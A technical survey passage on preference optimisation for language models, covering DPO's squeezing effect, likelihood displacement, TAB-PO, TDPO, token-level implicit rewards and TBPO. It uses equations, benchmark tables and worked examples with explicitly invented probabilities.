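Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, asked where the lost probability goes. Their answer starts with the push against the rejected response. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of token $i$ and $l$ is the rejected token, a step of size $\eta$ that lowers the log-probability of $l$ changes the scores by

$$\Delta z_l = -\eta\,(1 - \pi_l), \qquad \Delta z_i = \eta\,\pi_i \quad (i \ne l)$$

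Every other token's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable of them gains the most. After the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, tokens whose scores rose only a little can become less probable than before.

In a variant of the apple example, the rejected response reads "You said blue. That's lovely." The table shows invented probabilities for the word after "That's", with a step of size 1.

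| Next word | Before | Change in score | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.90 | +0.90 | 0.957 |
| not | 0.07 | +0.07 | 0.032 |
| wrong | 0.02 | +0.02 | 0.009 |
| lovely (rejected) | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

Penalising "lovely" has made the model more likely to write "That's right", the mistake the trainers wanted to remove, and has halved the chance of "That's not". Training on the chosen response doesn't directly correct this at this position, because that response never contains "That's". The damage would have been smaller if "lovely" had been more likely to begin with. With starting probabilities of 0.31 for "lovely" and 0.60 for "right", the same step would lower "not" only to 0.056.

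To test this on language models, Ren and Sutherland trained several models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. At regular intervals they measured the log-probability of many kinds of text, including the chosen and rejected responses, rephrasings of both and unrelated sentences. All of these fell during DPO. But the log-probability of the sequence made up of the model's top-ranked word at each position of the chosen response rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data. During SFT, the log-probability of the chosen responses had risen only from −130 to −90. The most probable words at each position need not make a good response, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that such a peaked distribution makes repeated phrases more likely.

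*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) describes the same pattern in code preference data. Under DPO, the chosen and rejected programs both became less probable, while the model's top-ranked output became more probable.

The theory predicts the most trouble when the rejected response comes from another model or a person, since the model in training probably assigns it a low probability. Ren and Sutherland therefore propose running SFT on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones, so that the rejected responses are no longer improbable when DPO begins. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with the ordinary one. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% as judged by ChatGPT and 60% as judged by Claude. After two more passes, the figures were 67% and 54%. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Ren's thesis, uses the same reasoning to explain why DPO often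 works better on responses sampled from the model itself. Such sampling does not always prevent the problem, however, because the models that lost their refusals were also training on their own responses.

Likelihood displacement is a fall in the chosen response's probability, and the squeezing effect is one mechanism that can cause it. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats them as the same thing, but separating them is more useful. The paper attributes the fall in probability to the push against rejected responses, which makes errors grow fastest in directions where the loss curves steeply. Its remedy keeps the DPO loss and changes the optimiser to one that discourages steep curvature.

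### TAB-PO: protecting uncertain tokens

The most important token in a chosen response can become less probable even if the response's total probability holds steady. Fodeh and colleagues call this preferred-token erosion, and it matters most in their extraction task, which uses JSON records. Suppose the chosen record labels "F1 score" as a `Metric` and the rejected record labels it as an `OtherScientificTerm`. During training, the probability of `Metric` drops from 0.60 to 0.40, which lowers its log-probability by 0.41. The log-probability of the chosen record's other tokens rises by 0.50 in total, and that of the rejected record falls by 3. The chosen record is now slightly more probable and the margin between the two records has grown by 3.09, but the model is more likely to get the label wrong.

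Fodeh and colleagues' method, Token-Adaptive Barrier Preference Optimization (TAB-PO), starts by building preference pairs. In each pair, the chosen output is the set of records that human annotators consider correct, and the rejected output is meant to contain a mistake the model would plausibly make. About 40% of the pairs come from ambiguities that experts noted while annotating. For the rest, they run the fine-tuned model on held-out texts, match its records to the correct ones by the passage they refer to, and count how often it mistakes each label for each of the others. They then pick a record whose label the model often gets wrong and replace the label with a frequent wrong guess. Other rejected outputs lack a record, contain a spurious one or link two records incorrectly. All rejected outputs follow the format's rules, so formatting errors don't distinguish them from the chosen outputs.

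The loss adds one term to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAB-PO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta) + \frac{\lambda}{\max(1, |G|)} \sum_{t \in G} -\log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})$$

$$G = \{t : \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) < \tau\}$$

The set $G$ contains the tokens of the chosen response whose current probability under the model is below the threshold $\tau$. The second term, which Fodeh and colleagues call a barrier, is ordinary SFT on those tokens alone. It stops acting on a token once the token's probability passes the threshold and resumes if the probability falls back below it. In the reference settings, $\tau$ is 0.87 and both $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are 0.5.

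With these settings, DPO multiplies each token's gradient by 0.25 at the start. If only one token is below the threshold, the barrier adds 0.5 to that token's factor. If ten are below it, the barrier adds 0.05 to each. The DPO factor shrinks as the margin grows, falling to about 0.001 at a margin of 12. The barrier's contribution doesn't shrink with the margin, so it continues to raise the gradient on an uncertain label after the DPO factor is nearly zero.

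The barrier also works where DPO has no effect. In the prefix shared by the preferred and rejected responses, DPO raises and lowers the same tokens equally, so the probability of a correct label there stays where SFT left it. TAB-PO can still raise that probability. It can also teach the model to include a record that the rejected output lacks, an omission that TD-DPO cannot correct by weighting tokens in the rejected response.

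The formula uses a threshold instead of directly identifying the tokens that carry a decision. This works because fine-tuned models usually assign high probability to brackets and field names but lower probability to labels. Fodeh and colleagues found that the barrier was most active on decision tokens and measured a shift in the overall gradient towards them. The barrier leaves the DPO term unchanged, so the formatting part of the update remains in full but makes up a smaller share of the total.

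The TAB-PO experiments covered six models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and two datasets, PV-Miner for patient messages and SciERC for scientific text. The metric was F1, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model finds, on a scale of 0 to 100. TAB-PO scored an average of 3.84 points higher than SFT on PV-Miner and 5.77 higher on SciERC, and it beat six other preference losses in nearly every comparison. Its largest gains on SciERC were in recognising that two phrases refer to the same thing (10.13 points) and in labelling relations (7.93).

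### What the threshold ablation shows

Fodeh and colleagues consider the barrier essential, mainly because of their results from changing its threshold. The reference scores in these tests match those of the 3-billion-parameter Llama. The table gives that model's F1 on PV-Miner for broad and fine labels.

| Threshold $\tau$ | Broad labels | Fine labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61.6 | 48.6 |
| 0.50 | 78.5 | 76.5 |
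| 0.87 | 80.5 | 78.1 |
| 0.95 | 80.3 | 77.9 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.87 to 0.25 reduced TAB-PO's scores by an average of 18.3 points over the three PV-Miner measures and by 4.3 points on SciERC. These drops don't show how much damage DPO does to unprotected tokens. With a threshold of zero, $G$ is always empty and TAB-PO becomes plain DPO, so a low threshold should give results close to DPO's. But with the badly chosen threshold of 0.25, TAB-PO scored 61.6 and 48.6, far below the 74.8 and 70.7 that DPO scored on the same model with no barrier.

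The averaging in the loss may explain the 18-point drop at a threshold of 0.25. Few tokens qualify at that threshold, so each can receive a large part of $\lambda$, and the update may shift abruptly from one very improbable token to another. Weakening the barrier by reducing $\lambda$ is a fairer test of how much protection the model needs. Cutting $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.1 lowered the score by only 0.94 points on PV-Miner and 1.09 on SciERC. Raising it to 2 added about 1.7 points on PV-Miner and almost nothing on SciERC. Protection seems to help by a point or two across this range, but the 18-point drop mostly reflects the choice of threshold.

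The data mattered about as much as the strength of the barrier. Increasing the number of rejected outputs per text from one to three added 3.12 points on PV-Miner and 0.55 on SciERC. Using only the experts' rejected outputs lowered the scores by 0.75 and 1.26 points, respectively.

### Restraining the rejected side

Another group of remedies limits the push against the rejected response. This push is likely to dominate because the logarithm is steep near zero. When the rejected response is 100 times less probable than the chosen one, taking a little probability from it increases the margin 100 times as much as giving the same amount to the chosen response.

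Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, found a related imbalance when they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. Under DPO, the model moved away from the reference model much faster along rejected responses than along chosen ones. Their method, TDPO, measures this movement at every token. Let $D$ be the sum, over the positions of a response, of the KL divergence from the reference model's next-token distribution to the trained model's. The better of their two versions uses the loss

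$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\Delta - \alpha\beta\,(D_l - \mathrm{sg}(D_w))\big)$$

where sg means that training treats $D_w$ as a constant. The model can therefore improve its loss by staying closer to the reference model along the rejected response, but not by drifting along the chosen one. This form of the divergence is large when the model abandons words that the reference model considered likely, so it should counteract squeezing.

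On HH-RLHF, TDPO with $\alpha = 0.5$ raised alignment accuracy from DPO's 59.4% to 67.3% and the entropy of responses, a measure of their variety, from 3.20 to 4.92. Larger values of $\alpha$ made it harder for the model to learn the preference. TDPO protects the model's general distribution but gives the chosen response no special support. *SLIME* (2026) is one of the methods that anchor the chosen response.

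For models that process images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already considers poor. Their loss is small, but DPO's weighting often fails to reduce their gradient enough. If this is right, better control of the rejected side would be enough to prevent squeezing, and the relative loss is not inherently at fault.

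The push against bad responses is also useful, so restraining it has a drawback. In the autism therapy experiments, SFT on the chosen responses achieved much less than DPO. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) examines separately the two halves of the DPO gradient, one raising the probability of chosen responses and the other lowering that of rejected ones. At first, the lowering half works against the overall direction of training. Later it begins to shape behaviour on inputs unlike the training data, which may help to explain why DPO generalises better than SFT. A constant restraint could weaken this later benefit along with the early harm.

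### What the advocates of token weights reply

Reweighting can also protect the chosen response. GAW-PO does this by reducing penalties, and TD-DPO does it by giving the probability of shared text a net upward push. A whole-response loss with an anchor first lowers that probability and then has to raise it again.

Protecting the preferred response can also be a form of token reweighting. TAB-PO's barrier in effect weights tokens, because it gives an extra upward push to the uncertain tokens of the chosen response. This resembles ConfPO's selection of improbable tokens, except that the barrier raises their probability in absolute terms and keeps the rest of the DPO loss.

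Their most serious objection is that an anchor treats the chosen response as correct. That is reasonable for records checked by annotators, but in conversation the chosen response may contain the bad tokens that worried Liu and colleagues. A fixed threshold is also a problem there, because free text can legitimately continue in many ways. With the invented probabilities from the earlier twelve-word apple answer, eight words fall below 0.87, including "You" and "picture", so TAB-PO would be close to ordinary SFT on the whole response. Fodeh and colleagues did not test TAB-PO on conversation.

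Adding token weights on top of the barrier, with more weight for labels, text passages and links than for formatting, raised scores by about 0.8 points on average on PV-Miner and 0.4 on SciERC. Scaling each response by its length added about 0.9 on PV-Miner. Once the uncertain tokens were protected, explicit weights therefore helped no more than a routine correction for length.

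## The case that the whole-response loss already assigns credit to tokens

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) conclude that a model trained on whole-response labels learns a reward for every token. The original DPO paper treats a response as a single choice, but they derive the same loss by treating each token as a separate choice. Their conclusion contradicts the usual assumption among advocates of token weights, that a label on a whole response cannot teach a model which tokens earned it. If they are right, weighting tokens equally is not a defect.

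### A reward for every token

In their derivation, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Each token earns a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ that nobody observes, and the Bradley–Terry model compares two responses by the sums of their token rewards. The aim is again to maximise reward minus a KL penalty. The best model $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

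where $V^*(s)$ is the value of a state, meaning the reward minus penalty that the best model can expect from there to the end of the response. It is zero once the response is complete. The right-hand side is the token's advantage, or how much the token improves on what the best model could expect at that point.

The left-hand side of the equation is the token's implicit reward. Summing the equation over a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus $V^*(s_0)$ on the right. That term depends only on the prompt, so it drops out just as $Z(x)$ did in the original derivation, and the result is the same DPO loss. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that this form loses no generality, because implicit rewards can reproduce the preferences that any set of token rewards would produce.

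In the apple example, suppose a reply earns a reward of 1 if it corrects the child and −1 if it agrees, given only at the last token. The reference model always begins with "You said blue." and continues with "Not quite" 20% of the time and "That's right" 80% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the value after "You said blue." is $\log(0.2e^{1} + 0.8e^{-1})$, or −0.18.

| Part of the text | Value before | Reward | Value after | Implicit reward |
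|---|---|---|---|---|
| You said blue. | −0.18 | 0 | −0.18 | 0 |
| Not | −0.18 | 0 | 1 | +1.18 |
| quite. Look at the apple in the picture. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| That's | −0.18 | 0 | −1 | −0.82 |
| right. Look at the apple in the picture. | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The reward comes at the end of the response, but all the credit goes to the word that decides the answer. The best model raises the probability of that word, "Not", from 0.20 to 0.65 and leaves the token probabilities in the closing sentence unchanged.

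*Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* starts from the same formula but draws the opposite conclusion, that adding up the token rewards with equal weights assumes every token contributes equally. This does not follow, because the rewards themselves can differ. In the example, every weight is 1, but the rewards range from −0.82 to 1.18.

One of that paper's own measurements fits the token-level reading. During DPO training, the first token of an undesired passage had a low probability, and the tokens after it had much higher ones because they followed from the first mistake. In the table, the blame likewise falls on "That's", and "right" only follows from it, whereas a text comparison would flag both words.

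### Planted errors in summaries

To see whether a trained model assigns credit this way, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with SFT and then with DPO on a public set of 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They then took summaries of three test posts and planted errors in a copy of each. In one, about a job offer, they changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The other two copies contained a "busted knee" and an "iPhone" that did not belong there.

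They then coloured each token by its implicit reward. Although the training labels compared only whole summaries, the planted words stood out, while the rewards of the other tokens changed little. In the job example, the model also identified the second error after the first had already made the summary wrong.

Rafailov and colleagues call this evidence qualitative and ask for a larger study. Three posts with conspicuous errors cannot show how often the method works. The squeezing effect could also explain the result, because DPO can make improbable text even less probable whatever its quality, and a 250k salary is improbable in a summary of a post that says 38k. A control with surprising but accurate words would distinguish this effect from credit assignment. TIS-DPO provides some of the missing quantitative evidence, since its best weights come from two DPO-trained models and agree fairly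 well with GPT-4's choice of important words.

A second test relies on the theory's implication that searching for a DPO model's most probable response amounts to searching for the one with the highest reward. Beam search keeps several partial responses at each step and extends the most probable ones. Keeping five raised the model's win rate against the preferred summaries by 10 to 15% over ordinary generation, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 posts. Keeping more made the summaries far too long and lowered the win rate. The gain is consistent with useful token rewards, but Rafailov and colleagues do not report beam search on the model before DPO, and it might have improved that model too.

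### Averaging across pairs

The derivation shows which tokens should receive credit once training has reached its optimum. The averaging argument for TIS-DPO's estimating models also suggests how training could reach that optimum. Over many pairs, the updates to an irrelevant word should roughly cancel, while those to a word that decides the preference should mostly go in the same direction.

Suppose that "Not" occurs in just one of the two responses in half of all pairs, and that nine times out of ten this is the chosen response. "Picture" occurs in just one response in 60% of pairs, with even odds of its being the chosen one. Counting each push as one unit gives these totals:

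| Number of pairs | Expected net push on "Not" | Typical net push on "picture", up or down |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 24 |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 245 |

The push on "Not" grows in proportion to the number of pairs, while the leftover push on "picture" grows only with its square root. But a response contains many irrelevant words, and a hundred words like "picture", each with its own random leftover, have a combined push about ten times as large as one. This combined push is 245 units at 1,000 pairs, more than half the push on "Not", and about 2,450 at 100,000 pairs, where it hardly matters. The autism therapy experiments used 912 pairs, so averaging may not have reduced the relative effect of irrelevant words very much.

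This count treats a word as the same wherever it occurs, although "picture" after "Not quite" and "picture" after "That's right" have different contexts. But pushes can also cancel within one context. Suppose that after "That's right." the model writes "Look" 70% of the time and "See" 30% of the time, and that ten rejected responses contain the two words in the same proportion. Each push against "Look" lowers its score by 0.3 units. Each push against "See" raises the score of "Look" by 0.7, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Seven of the former and three of the latter cancel exactly. In general,

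$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0$$

so the pushes at an irrelevant position average out to nothing over the model's own samples, provided that the DPO factor does not depend on which word the sample contains. They need not do so over someone else's. If another model wrote the rejected responses and always chose "See", DPO would keep pushing "See" down with nothing to offset it. Even responses the model sampled itself become less typical of it as training changes it.

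### Where the argument weakens

The proof requires data that cover the possible responses, a model flexible enough to represent the best policy, and training that reaches the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge the first condition when they write that the data determine how close the learned advantage comes to the true one. One pair determines only the difference between two sums. A model could fit the apple pair by making "Not" more probable or by making "Look" less probable after "That's right", and it can learn which is better only from other pairs.

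Even a very flexible model has trouble reaching the optimum. Most datasets label each pair only once, so the model can keep lowering the loss by widening the margin indefinitely. Developers stop after one or a few passes, and by then the DPO factor may have shrunk for many pairs, regardless of which tokens produced the margin. The ConfPO model trained only on probable tokens, for instance, separated the pairs without giving better answers.

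More data does not help if an irrelevant feature regularly accompanies the better response. If 80% of the responses that open with "Great question" are chosen, the net push on that phrase grows as fast as the push on a deciding word, and the model learns to flatter. Nothing in the labels alone shows that the phrase is irrelevant. Difference weighting would not necessarily help, since the phrase is a difference whenever only one response contains it. Minimal-edit pairs would help, because either both responses would contain the phrase or neither would.

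In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how much learned rewards depend on such surface features. They trained two kinds of reward model from the same six language models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the same preference data. An implicit reward model scores a response by its change in log-probability, as DPO does, while an explicit one computes a score from the hidden state at the end of the response. The explicit models ranked paraphrased or translated test responses more accurately, but the implicit models did as well or better on new subjects (mathematics and code).

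According to their analysis, the weakness under paraphrase arises because raising the implicit reward of one response can leave the reward of a differently worded response with the same meaning unchanged, or even lower it. The experiment scored whole responses, so it does not show which tokens received the credit, but it suggests that DPO attaches credit to particular wordings more than to their meaning.

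Accurate implicit rewards do not guarantee that a model can generate correct responses. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Its implicit rewards ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, slightly better than the explicit reward model's 98.0%, yet it did not generate a single correct route. If the reference model almost never produces a correct answer, training can multiply that answer's probability many times and still leave it tiny, even with perfect credit assignment.

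### Token weights change the reward that the loss fits

Defenders of DPO argue that token weights change the objective as well as the gradient. In the apple example, the correction's reward is 2 higher than the agreement's, so under the Bradley–Terry model people prefer the correction 88% of the time. DPO fits this preference when the implicit rewards of "Not" and "That's" differ by 2. If both words have a weight of 2, a difference of 1 is enough. The probability of "Not" then rises from 0.20 to only 0.40 instead of 0.65, so the fully trained model would still agree with the child more than half the time. A large weight acts like a large $\beta$ for that token and keeps its probability closer to the reference model's.

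Stopping training early has the opposite result, because the larger weight changes the probabilities of the deciding words faster. This is probably closer to what happens in practice, and it may explain how doubled weights could help TD-DPO. If so, the weights speed up learning in the right places but do not correct a mistaken assumption about how much each token contributes.

Weights based on text comparison also make a response's score depend on the other response in the pair. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* gives shared tokens a weight of 1 and difference tokens a weight of $1 + \min(1/p, \delta)$, where $p$ is the token's current probability and $\delta$ is a cap. If $\delta$ is at least 2, the word "not" at a probability of 0.5 has a weight of 3 when only one response contains it and 1 when both do. The difference-token weight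 shrinks as the word becomes more probable. Such a score does not correspond to any fixed reward for single responses, so the original proof no longer applies.

### Deriving the loss from token preferences

Another option is to model preferences at the token level from the start. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, point out that DPO, TDPO and TIS-DPO all assume a preference between whole responses, so good choices at each token are a by-product. Their method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), assumes a Bradley–Terry preference at every position between the chosen response's next token and the rejected response's, but still needs labels only on whole responses.

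The two tokens usually follow different text, so one of them may look better merely because its response was already ahead. TBPO corrects for this with a factor $c_t$ that depends on the text so far and not on the next tokens. With $\rho$ again for the change in a token's log-probability, the method computes

$$R_t = \big(c_t\, e^{\rho_{l,t} - \rho_{w,t}}\big)^{\beta}$$

and fits it to the odds that the rejected token is the better one. When the chosen response is already ahead, $c_t$ is below 1 and weakens the push at that position. One version, TBPO-Q, trains a small network to estimate $c_t$. The other, TBPO-A, computes it from the KL divergence between the two models.

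Nguyen and colleagues measure the mismatch with a Bregman divergence, one of a family of measures that includes DPO's logistic loss as a special case. With their settings, the loss at each position is $(R_t + \log R_t)/4$ plus a constant, and they average it over the length of the shorter response. They prove that the optimal token-level model minimises this loss, given enough capacity and data that cover every possibility.

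The proof also depends on an unusual model of preferences, which defines the probability that one response beats another as the product of its probabilities of winning at each position. With two positions at even odds, each response has a 1/4 chance of winning, so the two chances sum to 1/2 even though one response has to win. The product is the chance of winning at every position, whereas people label which response is better overall.

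TBPO also relies on averaging at least as much as DPO does. In DPO, a large margin on "Not" weakens the push on every token in the pair. TBPO gives "Look" its own loss, and with the settings above, the push at a position never falls below half its initial strength, however large the margin there.

Nguyen and colleagues trained two models on versions of UltraFeedback and averaged their scores on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. BPO applies the same kind of Bregman loss to whole responses.

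| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 55.6 | 63.8 |
| DPO | 59.3 | 66.2 |
| BPO | 58.3 | 65.7 |
| TDPO | 58.4 | 67.9 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.7 | 66.8 |
| TBPO-Q | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| TBPO-A | 60.7 | 70.5 |

The gain over DPO is about 4 points on Llama and 1.5 on Mistral. BPO did slightly worse than DPO, so the shape of the loss alone does not explain the gain. On Llama, fixing $c_t$ at 1 lowered the average to 68.4, so the position-by-position comparison and the correction each contributed about 2 points. Training took 41% to 54% longer than with DPO.

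These results are better evidence for a token-level objective than for a particular account of credit. TBPO ignores anything in the longer response past the length of the shorter one, and it gave shorter answers than the methods it was compared with in tests on dialogue and summaries. In the OTPO experiments, equalising the totals of the two responses accounted for most of the gain over DPO. Nguyen and colleagues did not include a version of DPO that compared only equal lengths, which would show how much of TBPO's lead has the same cause.

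## How much of the gradient reaches irrelevant tokens

If pushes on irrelevant words average out over many pairs, they mostly waste effort, and the amount wasted depends on their size. "Gradient dilution" can mean that most of a pair's update comes from words that don't decide the preference, or that the deciding words get a weaker push than they would without the other text. Fodeh and colleagues made both claims in March 2026, when they wrote that DPO spreads the learning signal over shared formatting while rare label tokens get weak, noisy updates. The two claims need separate tests because a deciding word can account for a tiny share of the update and still get its full push.

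### The common prefix drops out

In DPO, the common prefix contributes nothing to the update, because the upward and downward pushes cancel at every position $t$, as in the apple example:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t}) = 0$$

The March version of *TAB-PO* criticised the loss for spreading its signal over "largely identical outputs". A later version notes in an appendix that the gradients cancel on the shared tokens before the first difference, and it limits its claim about gradient dilution to tokens after that difference.

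How much text cancels depends on where the error is. In an example from Fodeh and colleagues, the model has to turn a clinician's short message ("No worries! Thank you for letting me know. Best wishes") into three records. One rejected output has the wrong label in the first record, so nearly all the formatting comes after the difference. Another lacks only the last record, so the first two records cancel completely. The potential for dilution is therefore very different in the two outputs, even though they contain a similar amount of formatting.

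The cancellation is exact only if both copies of a token have the same weight. SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length, so the weights differ when the lengths do. If the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one 60, each prefix token gets an upward push of 1/100 and a downward push of 1/60. The net push is downward, with 40% of the strength of the downward push alone. SimPO therefore makes the shared opening less probable when the chosen response is longer, and more probable when it is shorter. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, also makes the cancellation inexact because it usually switches off different parts for the two responses.

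### The same word after two different texts

After the first difference, a shared word follows different text in each response. The output layer, the last step of the model's computation, shows how much of the word's gradient is left. This layer multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax turns the scores into a vector of probabilities $p$. Let $e$ be a vector with a 1 in the word's place and 0 everywhere else. The gradient of the word's log-probability with respect to $W$ is $(e - p)h^\top$, so DPO's subtraction leaves

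$$R = (e - p_w)h_w^\top - (e - p_l)h_l^\top = (e - p_w)(h_w - h_l)^\top + (p_l - p_w)h_l^\top$$

where $w$ and $l$ mark the values in the chosen and rejected response. If the two hidden states are equal, the probabilities are equal too and both terms vanish. Otherwise the first term is proportional to the gap between the hidden states. The second depends on the difference in probabilities, which cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the same gap. Together they give the limit

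$$\lVert R \rVert \le \lVert h_w - h_l \rVert \left( \lVert e - p_w \rVert + \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert W \rVert\, \lVert h_l \rVert \right)$$

where $\lVert W \rVert$ is the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The remainder can therefore grow with the gap, and it is small wherever the model processes the word in nearly the same way in both responses.

The formula simplifies when the model makes the same predictions in both contexts, because the second term is then zero. If the hidden states also have equal lengths, the remainder depends only on the angle between them. The table compares this remainder with the sum of the two copies' gradient sizes before subtraction.

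| Cosine similarity of the hidden states | Share of the gradient size that remains |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 7% |
| 0.9 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0 | 71% |

The remaining gradient pushes a token's probability in opposite directions in the two contexts. In the apple example, it makes "picture" more probable after "Not quite" and less probable after "That's right".

Fodeh and colleagues state that the gradients of identical tokens after the first difference need not cancel, but they do not estimate how much remains. The remainder is probably largest just after the difference and in passages whose content depends on it, and small where the neighbouring words already determine what comes next. For instance, a quotation mark that closes a label is predictable whichever label precedes it. The formatting tokens that concern Fodeh and colleagues may therefore cancel more completely than ordinary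 prose.

Below the output layer, the gradient contributions from identical inputs still cancel, but there is no similarly simple formula for the size of what remains. The gradient from a later word also passes back through attention to earlier positions, including those of the differing words. Part of an irrelevant word's contribution to the update therefore changes how the model processes the relevant words.

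### Confident tokens have small gradients

Tokens to which the model already assigns high probability add little to the gradient, even before any cancellation. In the vector $e - p$, the entry for the actual token is one minus its probability, and the entries for all other tokens are negative and add up to the same magnitude. A token with probability 0.95 gets an upward push of 0.05 on its score, while a token with probability 0.4 gets 0.6, twelve times as much. Gradient size at the output layer is therefore roughly proportional to one minus the token's probability.

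Yoon and colleagues sampled 10 sentences and measured the size of each token's gradient over the whole of an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 base model at several stages of training. Most tokens had very small gradients and a few had very large ones, in both chosen and rejected responses. The link between low probability and large gradients, on which ConfPO relies, held throughout training. Tokens above and below the average probability had clearly different distributions of gradient size. The patterns were the same with SimPO and DPO. The sample is small, but the results agree with the derivation.

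They explain the pattern by writing the gradient of the log-probability as the gradient of the probability divided by the probability itself, and they attribute most of the variation between tokens to the denominator. If only the denominator mattered, a token with probability 0.4 would have a gradient 2.4 times that of a token with probability 0.95. The output-layer formula gives a factor of twelve, because the numerator also approaches zero as the token's probability approaches 1.

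In a loss that sums over tokens, the long tail of tokens with small gradients hardly affects the update. This implies that these tokens don't dilute training, contrary to what Yoon and colleagues suggest. If irrelevant tokens are mostly predictable, DPO already gives them little influence without any token weights.

The gradients were also measured for each response separately, before DPO subtracts one response from the other. Improbable tokens were spread about evenly along the responses, so the prefix the two responses share probably has its share of large gradients. These appear in the measurements but cancel in the DPO update.

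However, some predictable tokens are relevant, and some irrelevant ones are hard to predict. With the invented probabilities used earlier for "You said blue. Not quite. Look at the apple in the picture.", the two deciding words have a combined gradient size of 1.1, measured as one minus probability. The closing sentence has 1.85, mostly because the model could have continued in many ways other than "Look". The deciding words therefore account for 37% of the total, excluding the prefix. Formatting tokens rarely have so many plausible alternatives, so uncertain but irrelevant words are more likely to dilute the gradient in conversation than in structured records, even though records contain many brackets.

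### A pair with one deciding word

When Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, they analysed pairs that differ in a single token. In the example below, each response has 20 tokens. The first nine are shared, the tenth differs and has probability 0.4, and the last ten are shared and have probability 0.95 each. The table measures gradient size as one minus probability, summed over both responses, and leaves out the first nine tokens because their gradients cancel. The last column has 200 shared tokens after the difference instead of ten.

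| | 10 tokens after the difference | 200 tokens after the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Differing tokens as a share of all tokens | 5% | 0.5% |
| Gradient size of the differing tokens | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Gradient size of the later tokens | 1.0 | 20 |
| Differing tokens' share of gradient size | 55% | 6% |

In the short pair, the differing tokens account for over half the gradient's size but only a twentieth of the text. In the long pair, the later tokens together contribute more because there are so many of them. The model's confidence in the later tokens therefore keeps their combined gradient smaller than that of the differing tokens only up to a certain length.

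This count ignores the cancellation between the two responses' gradients at positions after the responses differ. If the two responses' hidden states at each later position have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and their predictions are the same, the later tokens' total falls from 1.0 to 0.22 in the short pair and from 20 to 4.5 in the long pair.

The two differing tokens follow identical text, so the probabilities in their gradients cancel, leaving +1 on the chosen token's score and −1 on the rejected token's. Counted as before, their net size is 1 instead of 1.2, and it stays at 1 however confident the model is. The differing tokens therefore account for 82% of the total in the short pair and 18% in the long one.

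Adding up sizes also treats all the pushes as if they pointed in the same direction. At the output layer, pushes on different words mostly affect different rows of $W$, so they are nearly at right angles to each other. Two hundred such pushes of 0.022 each combine to a length of 0.32, less than a third of the differing tokens' push. If the same word occurs 200 times with the same gap between its hidden states, the pushes add up to 4.5. Structured records are closer to this second case than varied prose is, because they repeat the same brackets and field names. For the same long pair, the deciding word may therefore provide 6% of the gradient or most of it, depending on how the pushes are added and how repetitive the later text is.

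In the March version of *TAB-PO*, Fodeh and colleagues varied the share of tokens that differed between chosen and rejected outputs, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Average F1 rose by 1.2 points over the basic version of their method when 15.8% of tokens differed, but by only 0.2 points when 7.7% differed. Dilution would produce this pattern, but pairs with fewer changes also have fewer errors to learn from, so the smaller gain could have occurred even if the shared text had no influence.

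### When added text weakens the deciding word

In a plain gradient step on a summed loss, extra text does not weaken the training signal on the deciding word. That word's term in the DPO gradient is the gradient of its log-probability times a factor shared by all tokens in the pair. Adding 200 words after it adds more terms but does not change this one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the shared factor is 0.05 at the start of training, whatever the response length. Extra text can weaken the deciding word's signal only if something else in the training procedure makes its update depend on the rest of the response.

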